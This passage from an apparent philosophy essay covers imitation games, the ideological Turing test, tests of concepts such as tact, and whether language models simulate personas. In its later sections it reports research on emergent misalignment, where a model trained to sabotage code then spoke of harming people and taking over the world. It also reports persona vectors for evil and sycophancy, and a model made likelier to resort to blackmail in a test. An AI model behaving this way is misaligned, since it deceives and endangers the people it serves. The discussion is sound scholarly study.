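The largest published set of games concerned religion. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, asked non-religious students in seven European countries to pass as active Christians. The researchers expected this to be easier in Italy and Poland, where even unbelievers hear a lot about Catholicism, than in more secular countries.

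At each site, active Christians first played the game in real time, which produced sets of questions with genuine answers. Between 165 and 241 new pretenders then answered these questions online. A new group of active Christians compared each pretender's answers with the genuine ones, with two judges for every pair.

The researchers counted a judgment as right or wrong only if the judge was fairly confident, and otherwise as "don't know". They calculated the pass rate as 1 − (right − wrong)/total. If 50 judgments out of 100 are right, 10 are wrong and 40 are "don't know", the pass rate is 1 − (50 − 10)/100, or 60%, although the pretenders fooled a confident judge only 10 times. A pass rate of 100% means that confident judges were wrong as often as they were right.

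| Site | Pass rate, first visit | Pass rate, second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Palermo | 99% | – |
| Wrocław | 93% | – |
| Budapest | 84% | 59% |
| Cardiff | 74% | 61% |
| Helsinki | 65% | 64% |
| Trondheim | 57% | 38% |
| Rotterdam | 24% | 17% |

The two Catholic sites ranked highest, as predicted. The Rotterdam result was a surprise, but the researchers repeated the test there a year later and found the same thing. They now think many of the Christian students there came from the nearby Dutch "Bible Belt", where orthodox Protestants have their own schools, newspaper and political party. Other students would have had few chances to hear them talk. The drops in Budapest and Trondheim are harder to explain. Evans and colleagues attribute the high first result in Budapest to sampling and an unfinished method.

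A pass rate also depends on the insiders. If Catholics in Palermo differ widely in what they believe and how often they pray, almost any answer will sound like one that some Catholic might give, and a pretender can pass without understanding much. The 189 pretenders there answered only six sets of questions between them, so a few undemanding questioners could have raised the pass rate. Many unbelieving students in Palermo had presumably been brought up as Catholics, which would make them more like the woman who has stopped believing in chastity than like a foreign observer.

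In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) removed some of this variation by giving everyone the same task. Eight blind and eight sighted people described aloud how they would cross a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. 221 judges then read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and said whether each was genuine. Arsal and colleagues scored the judges by sensitivity (*d*′), which is 0 for guessing and rises as a judge gets better at telling genuine descriptions from pretended ones.

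Blind judges were best at catching sighted people who pretended to be blind, with a *d*′ of 0.94. A judge with that score and no bias towards either answer would be right about 68 times in 100. Sighted judges who rarely met blind people scored 0.44, or about 59 in 100. Sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around scored 0.68, although their advantage over the other sighted judges could be due to chance. Sighted judges could sometimes tell when blind people were pretending to be sighted, with a *d*′ of 0.67, while blind judges did no better than guessing.

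Each group was better than the other at spotting people who were pretending to belong to it, so a test of an observer should use insiders as judges. It should also limit the length of answers. The genuine descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and the imitations 184, so a judge could have done quite well by counting words. But blind people wrote more partly because they knew more. One blind person explained how to wave a hand forward before stepping out, so that drivers turning right would know someone was about to cross.

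### The ideological Turing test

Caplan's proposal answered the economist Paul Krugman, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted this, and on Econlib (2011) he suggested a way to measure it. He would join a chat room with five liberals who have doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who is not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians. Readers who voted at random would pick the pretender one time in six, so a perfect impostor should get about a sixth of the votes.

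Caplan considered the ability to pass a sign of objectivity and wisdom. It may be, but a confidence trickster who studies his victims could pass too. One reader who commented on the post suspected that a liberal playing a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than he would fool conservatives, which fits what Arsal and colleagues later found about blind and sighted judges. Another commenter, an American Jew, was sure he could pretend to be a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pretend to be Jewish.

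Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, soon tried the test by writing arguments as a liberal would. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He pointed out that they knew he was a libertarian and were therefore wary. He had also used little aggressive rhetoric. If that made him unconvincing, he may have understood the liberals' arguments and failed only to sound like the liberals his readers knew.

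*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment that used the test with 203 participants, mostly university students. Each argued either for their own side or for the opposite side on a divisive policy, such as a law on abortion. Some debated in an anonymous chat and others only wrote a statement. Their peers then judged who had argued best and who was pretending, and participants earned more if they were judged both persuasive and sincere.

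The researchers studied how pretending to hold an opposing view affects the person doing it. People who wrote for the opposite side moved towards it, or towards the middle, by 0.91 standard deviations, and two to six weeks later they were still 0.73 from where they had started. Those who debated for the opposite side moved by 0.61 (the abstract gives 0.51) and were at 0.50 later. Participants' feelings about people who disagreed with them changed less. Writing made these feelings warmer by 0.45 standard deviations, but the effect had gone by the follow-up. Debating made them warmer by 0.26 at first and 0.37 later. The comparison between writing and debating is shaky because the researchers ran all the debates first and only 52 people took part in the writing sessions.

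Right after the session, participants whom the judges found both authentic and persuasive had changed their positions slightly less than the others had, so a convincing performance was not a sign of conversion. Still, an observer who spends an afternoon passing as an insider may leave with somewhat different views.

### Forty remarks

Neither test reliably shows whether someone can sort new cases, because a judge may never ask about a hard one. For a thick concept, we can test this directly. Suppose the visitor is trying to understand what people here call tactless. We write short descriptions of 40 remarks he has not come across and ask a panel of insiders which are tactless. In this invented example, the majority says 20 are.

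Three people then judge the same remarks. The first is a rule-follower, who has concluded from past cases that a remark is tactless if it mentions something the listener finds embarrassing. The second is the visitor, who imagines caring about the listener's feelings. The third is a typical insider, who was not on the panel and simply says what he thinks.

Thirty of the remarks are ordinary. We chose the other ten because applying the rule to them leads to a different judgment than understanding the evaluative point of the concept. In one, a woman jokes about failing her driving test and a friend joins in. The rule-follower calls this tactless, but the insiders don't. Another is the loud congratulations at the next desk. Nobody mentions the failure, so the rule-follower sees nothing wrong, but the insiders find it tactless.

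| Who judges | Matches on 30 ordinary remarks | Matches on 10 chosen remarks | Matches on all 40 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower | 27 | 1 | 28 | 0.40 |
| Imaginative observer | 28 | 8 | 36 | 0.80 |
| Typical insider | 28 | 9 | 37 | 0.85 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

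Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement here is 0.5, because the majority calls half the remarks tactless and someone who answered at random would match it on about half of them, however often he said "tactless". The rule-follower matches on 28 of 40, or 0.70, so his kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.40. For the imaginative observer it is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, and for the insider (0.925 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.85.

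Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a concept rarely applies. Suppose the panel had called only four of the 40 remarks tactless. Someone who answered "not tactless" every time without reading the remarks would match the panel on 36, as many as the imaginative observer. But his observed agreement and chance agreement would both be 0.90, so his kappa would be 0.

### Why the ten chosen cases matter most

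On the ordinary remarks, the rule-follower has only one fewer match than the other two. If we had tested him on those alone, he would have matched the insiders on 90% of them. With half of them tactless, his kappa would have been 0.80, the same as the imaginative observer's on the full test, and we might well have concluded that the rule was all anyone needed.

How much a correct answer helps us identify the observer depends on how likely each candidate was to give it. Going by the scores in the table, the imaginative observer has an 80% chance of matching the insiders on a chosen remark, and the rule-follower has a 10% chance. So if we don't know which of them we are testing, a correct answer on a chosen remark multiplies the odds that it is the imaginative observer by eight. A correct answer on an ordinary remark hardly changes the odds, since both get about nine in ten right.

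The rule-follower's score of 1 is also much worse than guessing, which would have given him about 5. He scored so low because he applies his rule consistently and we picked remarks on which it gives the wrong answer. So a kappa means little unless we know how the tester chose the cases. On a test with 40 remarks like the chosen ten, the rule-follower would match the insiders on about four and have a kappa of −0.80.

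Before anyone answers, the tester should write down the best rule he can find and choose the cases. He should include some remarks that the rule wrongly counts as tactless and some tactless remarks that it misses, so that an observer can't do well by favoring one answer. He should also include some odd-sounding remarks that the rule classifies correctly. Otherwise an observer could follow the rule, reverse its verdict whenever a remark sounds odd, and score 9 out of 10 without thinking about anyone's feelings.

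The insiders decide what counts as a correct answer, because the tester may be wrong about the concept's evaluative point. If they see nothing wrong with the loud congratulations, the tester has learned something about tact and should not mark the observer down for agreeing with them.

### How far insiders agree

The typical insider differs from the majority on three remarks, but this doesn't mean that he fails to understand "tactless". He may think that adults should be able to hear about other people's driving tests. We can't expect an observer to match the insiders more closely than they match one another, so we should compare the observer's 0.80 with 0.85 rather than with 1.

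If the insiders disagreed more, the standard for the observer would be lower. Suppose a typical insider matched the majority on only 32 of the 40 remarks, which gives a kappa of 0.60. An observer who also scored 0.60 would be doing as well as the insiders, though the same score would be poor on the original test. An observer who matched the majority on all 40 would be good at predicting what most people say, but he would not understand tact better than the insiders do.

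People who share a general outlook can disagree a good deal about particular judgments. *The Moral Debater* (2022) reports how six people, some liberal and some conservative, judged the effectiveness of arguments. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 for all six, 0.35 among the liberals and 0.51 among the conservatives. The higher figures within each group may partly reflect the groups' smaller size, because W tends to be higher when there are fewer judges. If three people rank things at random, W averages about 0.33, so if there were three liberals, their agreement was barely above chance.

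To measure the ceiling fairly, we should compare each insider with the majority of the others, because otherwise his own vote counts toward the majority he is supposed to match. We should also look at how the panel split on each remark. If 15 insiders divide eight to seven, one person changing his mind would reverse the "correct" answer, so an observer who gets it wrong has hardly made a mistake. It would be better to ask the observer which remarks the insiders will disagree about. Foreseeing that they will split over what to tell the despairing novelist shows more understanding than happening to guess the winning side.

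Forty remarks are too few to show that the typical insider is better than the imaginative observer. They differ by one remark, and the margin of error on a kappa of 0.80 is nearly 0.2 either way. To detect a small difference, we would need several hundred remarks, and more of them should be of the kind that separated the observer from the rule-follower.

### What a pass leaves open

Mastering a concept involves several abilities, and an observer can pass one of these tests while lacking some of them. In conversation he may say that tact is about sparing people's feelings, tell the story of the driving test, and sound like an insider, yet still congratulate the wrong person in front of the wrong colleague. Collins and Evans would say that interactional expertise includes sound judgment as well as fluent talk, but seven questions may not show whether he has both. The observer should therefore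 take both kinds of test. He could sort the 40 remarks and write a sentence or two explaining each verdict. Insiders could then read his reasons one at a time, mixed with those of other insiders, and say which sound wrong.

He might also succeed by relying on a stereotype. An unbeliever who gives the typical Catholic answer to every question may convince the judges more easily than a real Catholic with unusual views. For tact, the stereotype might be a person who never brings up anything unpleasant, which gives the right answer for most remarks. But when a man is about to give a speech with his flies undone, a tactful friend quietly tells him, and an observer who relies on the stereotype will expect insiders to disapprove of the remark. If the test includes no remarks like this, he will pass. The tester therefore has to think of several ways to get the right answers without understanding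 the concept, and choose cases where each of them fails.

Passing the test also doesn't show whether the observer cares about tact himself. This doesn't matter for Williams's purposes, because his observer needs only a disengaged grasp of the concept. But a sincere convert and a sceptical visitor could give identical answers about what insiders would say. To tell them apart, we have to ask each one separately what he himself thinks of the 40 remarks, and preferably also observe how he behaves at lunch. If the visitor's own verdicts were far from the insiders' before the test and close to them afterwards, his own performance may have persuaded him, as seems to have happened to some of the students in the experiment by Gamba and colleagues.

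A score of 36 also doesn't show that the observer got it by imagining anything, since he may have had a better rule than the rule-follower's. To test whether imagination helps, we could give two groups of visitors the same notes about tact and have insiders correct both groups on the same 20 practice remarks. One group would write down a rule and revise it after every correction, and the other would imagine the listener's feelings and revise what they had imagined. If the imaginers then did much better on new cases like the chosen ten, Williams's proposal would have some experimental support. If the rule-writers did just as well, an observer of tact could do without imagination, though he might still need it for *hasham*.

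## What it means to say that a language model simulates personas

We could give the forty remarks to a language model as easily as to a visitor. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. It can answer as a tactful colleague, a devout Catholic or an old woman of the Awlad 'Ali, and researchers often say that it simulates these characters, or personas. Philosophers of mind use the same word for what an observer does when he imagines sitting in the tent and waits to see whether he feels uncomfortable, but it isn't obvious that the two activities have much in common.

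### How predicting text leads to many voices

Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Developers first train it on text people wrote, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

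The next word often depends on who is writing or speaking, even though this procedure isn't defined in terms of characters. Suppose a story so far ends with "The old woman saw that her hostess had left her face bare, and thought". Grammar allows thousands of continuations, and a model can narrow them down only if it has picked up from the story what this woman cares about, or at least what women like her tend to say next.

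*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) used a toy encyclopedia to show how a network can learn writers' beliefs from their text. A third of the writers believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with the first type of writer and 33% with the second. Partway through an article, a simple calculation on the numbers the network computes as it processes text, called its activity, identified the type of writer with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network off with activity typical of the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

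These authors had beliefs but nothing like concerns. A 2017 experiment, which Andreas also discusses, comes closer to evaluation. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit's activity matched reviewers' ratings, simplified to good or bad, 92% of the time, though the network was never given the ratings. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network generate glowing or hostile reviews.

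Andreas concludes that a network can represent an author's beliefs and aims, and that these representations steer what it generates. This does not show that the network itself has beliefs and aims. The encyclopedia network generated articles that contradicted one another, so one could not say which set of statements it believed.

### A mask with nobody behind it

Earlier writers on AI mostly imagined systems that pursue a goal, obey orders or answer questions. *Simulators* (janus, 2022), the essay that gave the simulator view its name, argues that a model trained to predict text is none of these. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that janus was writing in September 2022, just before ChatGPT was released.

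The essay compares the trained network to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, we don't say the laws of physics got the questions wrong, even though everything the student did obeyed those laws. Likewise, janus distinguishes the simulator (the network) from the simulacra (the characters and things in the text it generates). The network can generate a character who wants to rob a bank and, just as readily, the guard who stops him.

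janus saw no evidence that the network is itself an agent, even one that only wants to play roles well. janus argues that such an agent should also want text that is easier to predict, and should try to get it. Training on fixed text doesn't encourage this, because the network's output never affects what it has to predict next.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to chatbots. Developers can turn a predictive model into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a hidden script that introduces a helpful assistant and shows a sample of its dialogue. The model then continues the script. If its training ended before the 2022 World Cup final, it may name France as the champions, as a knowledgeable person would have in 2018.

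Simulating a persona is more like improvised theatre than a rehearsed play. If you ask a chatbot to think of an object for twenty questions, it doesn't settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if you regenerate the final reveal, it may name a different object that also fits. (Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid this by recording an object in hidden notes.) They think a chatbot's character works similarly. Many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some out.

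If an anthropologist questioned the old woman's persona, it might likewise say in one run that a hostess with her face uncovered had no *hasham*, and in another that the hostess had done nothing wrong. Both answers could fit everything in the prompt. A real old woman may also be undecided, but her answer depends on a life she has already lived.

### How later training favours one character

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which are trained only to predict text. Developers now train their models further on conversations, reinforcing the kinds of answer they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, from the many the network can already simulate. On their account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on an answer that only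 a certain sort of character would give makes the Assistant more like that character.

This would explain an odd result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security flaws into code for users who had not asked for them. The model then began saying, on unrelated topics, that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Somebody who secretly sabotages your code is probably malicious in other ways too. When other researchers added a request for insecure code to the prompts, training on the same code no longer had this effect. Marks and colleagues compare this with children, who learn to bully if praised for bullying, but learn to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

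Researchers have also looked for personas inside the networks. They search for a direction, a pattern of change in the network's activity, that accompanies some trait. Then they "steer" the model by adding the pattern while it generates text, and see whether its behaviour changes. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, identified "persona vectors" that control character traits, including evil and sycophancy. Both prompts and training can strengthen or weaken these vectors.

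Marks and colleagues summarise two further findings that connect such directions with characters in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned. The feature also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and turning it up or down increased or reduced the misbehaviour. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. Steering towards the other end made models stop identifying as an AI assistant, and emotional conversations could move them in the same direction. The axis existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

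### What critics object to

When a language model simulates a scene, we can be certain only that it extends the text. How it chooses the next word is a separate question. The word "simulator" is easily misread to mean that the network contains a small copy of the tent and the people in it, and runs the scene forward to determine what they do.

Critics also object that predicting a text can require different abilities from writing it. Suppose a web page lists some very large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply primes together, but a network that predicts the page perfectly has to factor each number, which is much harder. So a network that predicts the old woman's verdicts well doesn't necessarily reach them the way she does.

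Another criticism is that post-trained models no longer just predict. Marks and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that said a coin toss would decide between two tasks and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a simple probability problem, which Claude usually prefers, and tails meant writing a program to work out how best to poison a city's water. The Assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant, because the model was completing the user's words, but it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias towards the preferred task appeared across 50 variants of the test. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

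Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the network generates, or the network itself may have acquired preferences. People who suspect that the network has its own preferences sometimes picture it as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day take it off. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, but they note that outside conversations, post-trained models usually produce much the same text as base models, with no sign of aims of their own. This makes the strong version of the shoggoth view less plausible, though it doesn't explain the coin.

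### What the model starts from

For a model, the prompt serves the same function as the observer's pretended beliefs and concerns. It can include, for example, a statement that the old woman's family has quarrelled with this household and may be ready to make peace.

Prompts often describe a persona's character as well, which Goldie warned observers against. A prompt that says "You are a modest woman" may produce a woman who keeps mentioning her modesty. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used a less direct method, among others, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They gave a model up to 32 questions about a historical figure's life, with first-person answers that did not name the figure. The more answers they included, the more fully the model adopted the persona.

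No prompt describes an outlook completely. The observer fills the gaps from his own outlook, but a model fills them from what it has learned from text, which may include more writing about Bedouin women than by them. After post-training, the model may also draw on the Assistant persona's outlook.

An observer who imagines a community's outlook knows that he is pretending. For a base model, a believer's real letter and an invented one are both just text to continue. But if a chatbot has first agreed to play a believer, that agreement is part of the text it continues.

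### Whether the model runs the valuing

Once the observer has set the scene, he lets his own feelings respond to it. A model might do something similar, or it might only predict the words people use to express such feelings. The best evidence on this comes from research on emotions and preferences.

In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams examines work from Anthropic in which Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They recorded a pattern of activity for each emotion. The patterns differed mainly along a dimension that correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The researchers also wrote messages from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the model's activity shifted along this dimension. The patterns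 also affect behaviour. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test.

This looks like more than a store of emotional phrases. But the model used the same patterns for the emotions of the Assistant, the user and characters in stories. Iwan Williams points out that thinking a friend is upset is different from being upset, and that the patterns may be more like beliefs about what characters feel.

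He accepts that the shared patterns don't settle the matter, because people probably also use some of the same machinery for their own emotions and other people's. Simulation theorists take this as support for their view, and the study of disgust by Wicker and colleagues is consistent with it. But we already knew that people feel disgust, whereas we don't know whether a model has any feelings of its own.

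Preferences give the model a slightly better case. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and fiction, and worked out from the choices how much each task was worth to the model. They then trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a network's activity, to predict these values. With an evil persona, the sign of the probe's response flipped. Iwan Williams reports that shifting the network's activity along the probe's direction could make one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, choose a task it would otherwise have avoided.

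At least one model has a representation that ranks options it has not seen, varies with the persona and can influence choices. An observer who takes up someone else's concerns needs something with these three features. But steering had no effect on the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the direction left ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the direction is at most part of what produces them. Choosing between a mathematics problem and a short story is also very different from judging a bare face. A closer test would be to find a direction for deference to elders, weaken it, and see whether the old woman's persona becomes more lenient in exactly the cases where her neighbours would say that deference is at stake.

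The observer finishes by attributing his reaction to the woman. A model that writes in her voice skips this step, as Gordon thought simulators usually can, and just outputs "She has no *hasham*". If we ask the Assistant what the old woman would say, it attributes an answer to her, but the model may do this without first generating anything in her voice. We could ask both ways, and where the answers differed, we would know that the Assistant was not just reporting what her persona says.

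### Whether anyone withholds endorsement

The observer never endorses the outlook he imagines. He can imagine admiring deference because he has his own views to return to. If janus is right, a base model has no views that conflict with the old woman's, so it does not withhold endorsement as the observer does, or have to keep the persona separate from itself as an actor playing a bigot does.

After post-training, the Assistant has fairly stable views, and these might persist beneath the old woman's when it plays her, as an actor's do. Sturgeon and colleagues looked for signs of this in factual beliefs, which are easier to check than values. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, which is fairly weak by 2026 standards.

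One experiment used ten historical figures and five general types from the past. It compared false statements that each persona would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. For Darwin, one of the believed statements was that light travels through an invisible ether. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements then estimated how strongly the network's activity represented each one as true. The probe's scores were scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

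The researchers also tested how committed the model was to a persona's beliefs. They had it assert a belief, told it that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it stood by it. In separate tests, they asked questions whose answers depended on the belief.

Prompting alone produced convincing characters but hardly changed the probe's outputs. The table compares three kinds of further training: light training on 300 in-character answers, full character training based on a written description of the persona's outlook, and training on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment.

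| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Full character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Bad medical advice gives the model no historical persona, so the researchers tested the model on other falsehoods. The shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. The figure for character training, from elsewhere in the paper, is the difference between believed and rejected falsehoods, measured in another part of the network.

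The lightly trained models talked like people of the period without treating period beliefs as true, which makes them look like good observers. When challenged, they often gave up a belief while staying in character. But a Victorian who believed in the ether would hardly have abandoned it because someone said that experts disagreed, so part of the models' behavior did not come from the character. It may have come from a general tendency of chatbots to back down, since these same models stood by true claims only 65% of the time.

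Light training therefore seems to have contained the persona's beliefs without protecting the persona from outside influence, which is only half of quarantine. Full character training produced personas that kept their beliefs, but it also changed the probe's readings, and the models denied modern truths more often than before, by 37.5 percentage points. Because the character's prompt was still in place, we can't tell whether Darwin's opinions would have appeared when someone wanted help with biology homework.

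Emergent misalignment clearly spreads beyond the topic of the training. After training on medicine, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of general questions, compared with none before. The training also changed how the network represented truth much more than light persona training did. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that playing Darwin retrieves a character the network already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the network's worldview.

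Their probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the network treats it as true. It also only weakly predicted which individual claims a persona would defend (a correlation of 0.21), though the link held for 14 of the 15 personas. The experiment covered beliefs about the ether, not values such as the conviction that deference is admirable. Our evidence on values is the coin toss, which suggests that the Assistant's preferences can influence words attributed to someone else.

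A prompted persona is fairly well contained, at least where facts are concerned, but this may be because a prompt leaves the network's weights unchanged, rather than because anything holds the persona's beliefs at a distance. If the next conversation starts without the prompt, the persona is gone. An ethnographer who has spent a year imagining a community's outlook cannot be reset like this. The more developers train a persona into the network, the less they can rely on this protection.

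### The model, the persona or neither

If a model playing the old woman sorts new cases of *hasham* as well as her neighbours do, we might say that the model itself has grasped the concept. Every persona draws on the same network, which can produce the old woman's verdict, her hostess's reply and a sociologist's comment on both. The model could have something like a disengaged grasp of the concept, and the patterns for emotions and preferences may be the beginnings of the responsiveness to reasons that Queloz expects of a disengaged user.

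Unlike Bernard Williams's observer, a base model has no outlook of its own from which to speak of "what they call F". If it predicts the community's verdicts in a way that no person does, it may correctly identify what counts as *hasham* without capturing the concept's evaluative point.

Perhaps the persona grasps the concept. Marks and colleagues think we can reasonably attribute beliefs and values to a character in a story even if we shouldn't attribute them to the network behind it. In this sense we can say that Emma Bovary loves luxury, but Flaubert had to notice things for her. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin defend the stronger view that a network realises personas rather than playing them, and that any mental states belong to the persona. On this view, the old woman would be an insider with an engaged grasp of the concept, and nobody would be observing her.

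Iwan Williams leans towards the view that the network only plays a part. A persona's behaviour seems to depend on a fairly small set of representations that control access to the rest. A person who keeps in mind the aim of playing a character might work like this, whereas human personality seems to emerge from many things at once. The game of twenty questions also counts against the stronger view, since a persona with two incompatible opinions about the same hostess can hardly have a settled belief about her.

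The Assistant is also a persona, and it is more like Williams's ethnographer than the old woman or the bare network is. The Assistant can speak in the old woman's voice, then stop, explain what her people call *hasham*, and say that it doesn't judge women that way. If personas can grasp concepts at all, the Assistant could have the disengaged grasp that an observer needs.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues for "neither". On his account, to make a claim is to take a position in a practice where others can challenge you, ask for your reasons and hold you responsible. When a model generates "She has no *hasham*", only the people who read the sentence take part in this practice. They decide whether it is correct and answer for what they do with it. Better performance would not change this, because Fenoglio's criterion is a model's standing among speakers, not its abilities.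 He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems that standing.

This is a strong argument against crediting a model with an engaged grasp of a concept, which includes being bound by it, but a weaker one against crediting it with a disengaged grasp. The women at the washtub could scold Abu-Lughod because she lived among them. No samurai can hold a historian accountable, yet the historian may still understand what loyalty meant to samurai. Fenoglio could reply that the historian is accountable to other historians, while the model is accountable to nobody. That is a good reason not to let the model take the blame for a bad ethnography, but it doesn't show that the model failed to understand what it read.

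These views also suggest different tests. If the persona grasps *hasham*, we should question one old woman at length and check whether her verdicts are consistent. If the network grasps it, we should ask the old woman, the hostess, the young brother-in-law and the Assistant about the same bare face. Their verdicts may differ, but the differences should be those we would expect from each one's position in the tent.

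## How well language models play insiders

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models can judge *hasham* as the Awlad 'Ali do, or a comparable test for honour or face. The closest study concerns *taarof*, the Iranian practice of ritual politeness in which people decline things they would like and insist on offering things they may not want to give. For example, a taxi driver may end a ride by saying "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger knows to insist on paying, but a foreigner might thank the driver and get out.

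### Coffee, tea and taxi fares

Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 short scenes set in Iran for *We Politely Insist* and had five language models reply as one of the people in them. About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. GPT-4 judged whether each reply did what Iranians would expect, using the researchers' notes from academic and ethnographic sources. Its verdicts matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. For comparison, 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who have a family connection to the language) and 11 people who were not Iranian replied to 30 of the scenes.

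| Who replied | Suitable replies where taarof is called for | Suitable replies where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did no better than the non-Iranians in scenes that called for taarof. A standard classifier rated 84% of the replies by one model, Llama 3, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% of its replies suited those scenes. It tended to accept offers at once and to thank people for compliments instead of playing them down.

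These models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text) are old by now, and today's models may do much better. There seems to be no retest on newer models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still relies on the 2025 result.

Models also gave some suitable replies for the wrong reasons. In one scene, a woman offers to pay for dinner. Taarof requires her friend to insist on paying, whether a man or a woman makes the offer. GPT-4o did insist, but explained that it was customary for the man to pay, although nobody had told it that it was playing a man. Sadr and colleagues then compared 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the other speaker was a man or a woman. GPT-4o replied suitably to women 43.6% of the time and to men 30.9% of the time. A model that relies on chivalry will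 do worse when a man offers to pay, because chivalry gives it no reason to insist on paying instead. Iranians may also use more taarof with women, which could explain part of the difference.

Two other scenes come close to separating a rule from its evaluative point. In one, a boss gets up to pour himself coffee and asks an employee if he wants some. The employee should decline at first. In the other, an employee has brought a traditional tea from his culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who would seem disrespectful if she declined. The rule "decline the first offer" works for the coffee but not the tea. Someone could get both right by seeing that declining the coffee saves the boss some trouble, while the employee has already made the tea and would like people to try it.

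But the tea scene was easy for these models because they usually accepted offers at once, so even a model with no knowledge of taarof would have answered correctly. Such scenes are a useful test only after a model has learned to refuse things. Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 532 examples, including pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies. On new scenes that called for taarof, its score rose from 37% to 79%. On the 27 new scenes where taarof was out of place, its suitable replies rose from 17 to 19, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. It may have learned a longer list of rules, though, since the new scenes probably involved many of the same customs as the training scenes.

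### Knowing a custom and noticing a breach

Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, tested seven small models on a wider range of Iranian customs and superstitions. The models correctly answered 76.7% of factual multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit people put on the table for Yalda night (pomegranate). They got only 55.4% right when they had to apply a custom to a scene, such as explaining why a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon (a "cold" food in traditional Persian medicine).

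The models also judged pairs of scenes, one in which people kept a custom and one in which they broke it. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters the room and everyone younger either stands up or greets her warmly from their seats. Most models accepted both. Gemma 3, the largest, accepted 92% of the scenes that followed a custom but rejected only 31% of those that broke one. It judged about 61% of all the scenes correctly, compared with the 50% a model would get by accepting every scene.

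A model with the rule "stand up when an elder comes in" would judge both scenes with the aunt correctly, so the pairs test knowledge of the rule but not understanding of what standing up is for. We could test that understanding by putting a baby who has finally fallen asleep on one nephew's lap and asking whether he too should stand. The researchers wrote the questions and answers from their own experience of Iranian life and did not give the test to other Iranians, so we can't tell how many insiders would agree with them.

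### Why accuracy can reward the wrong model

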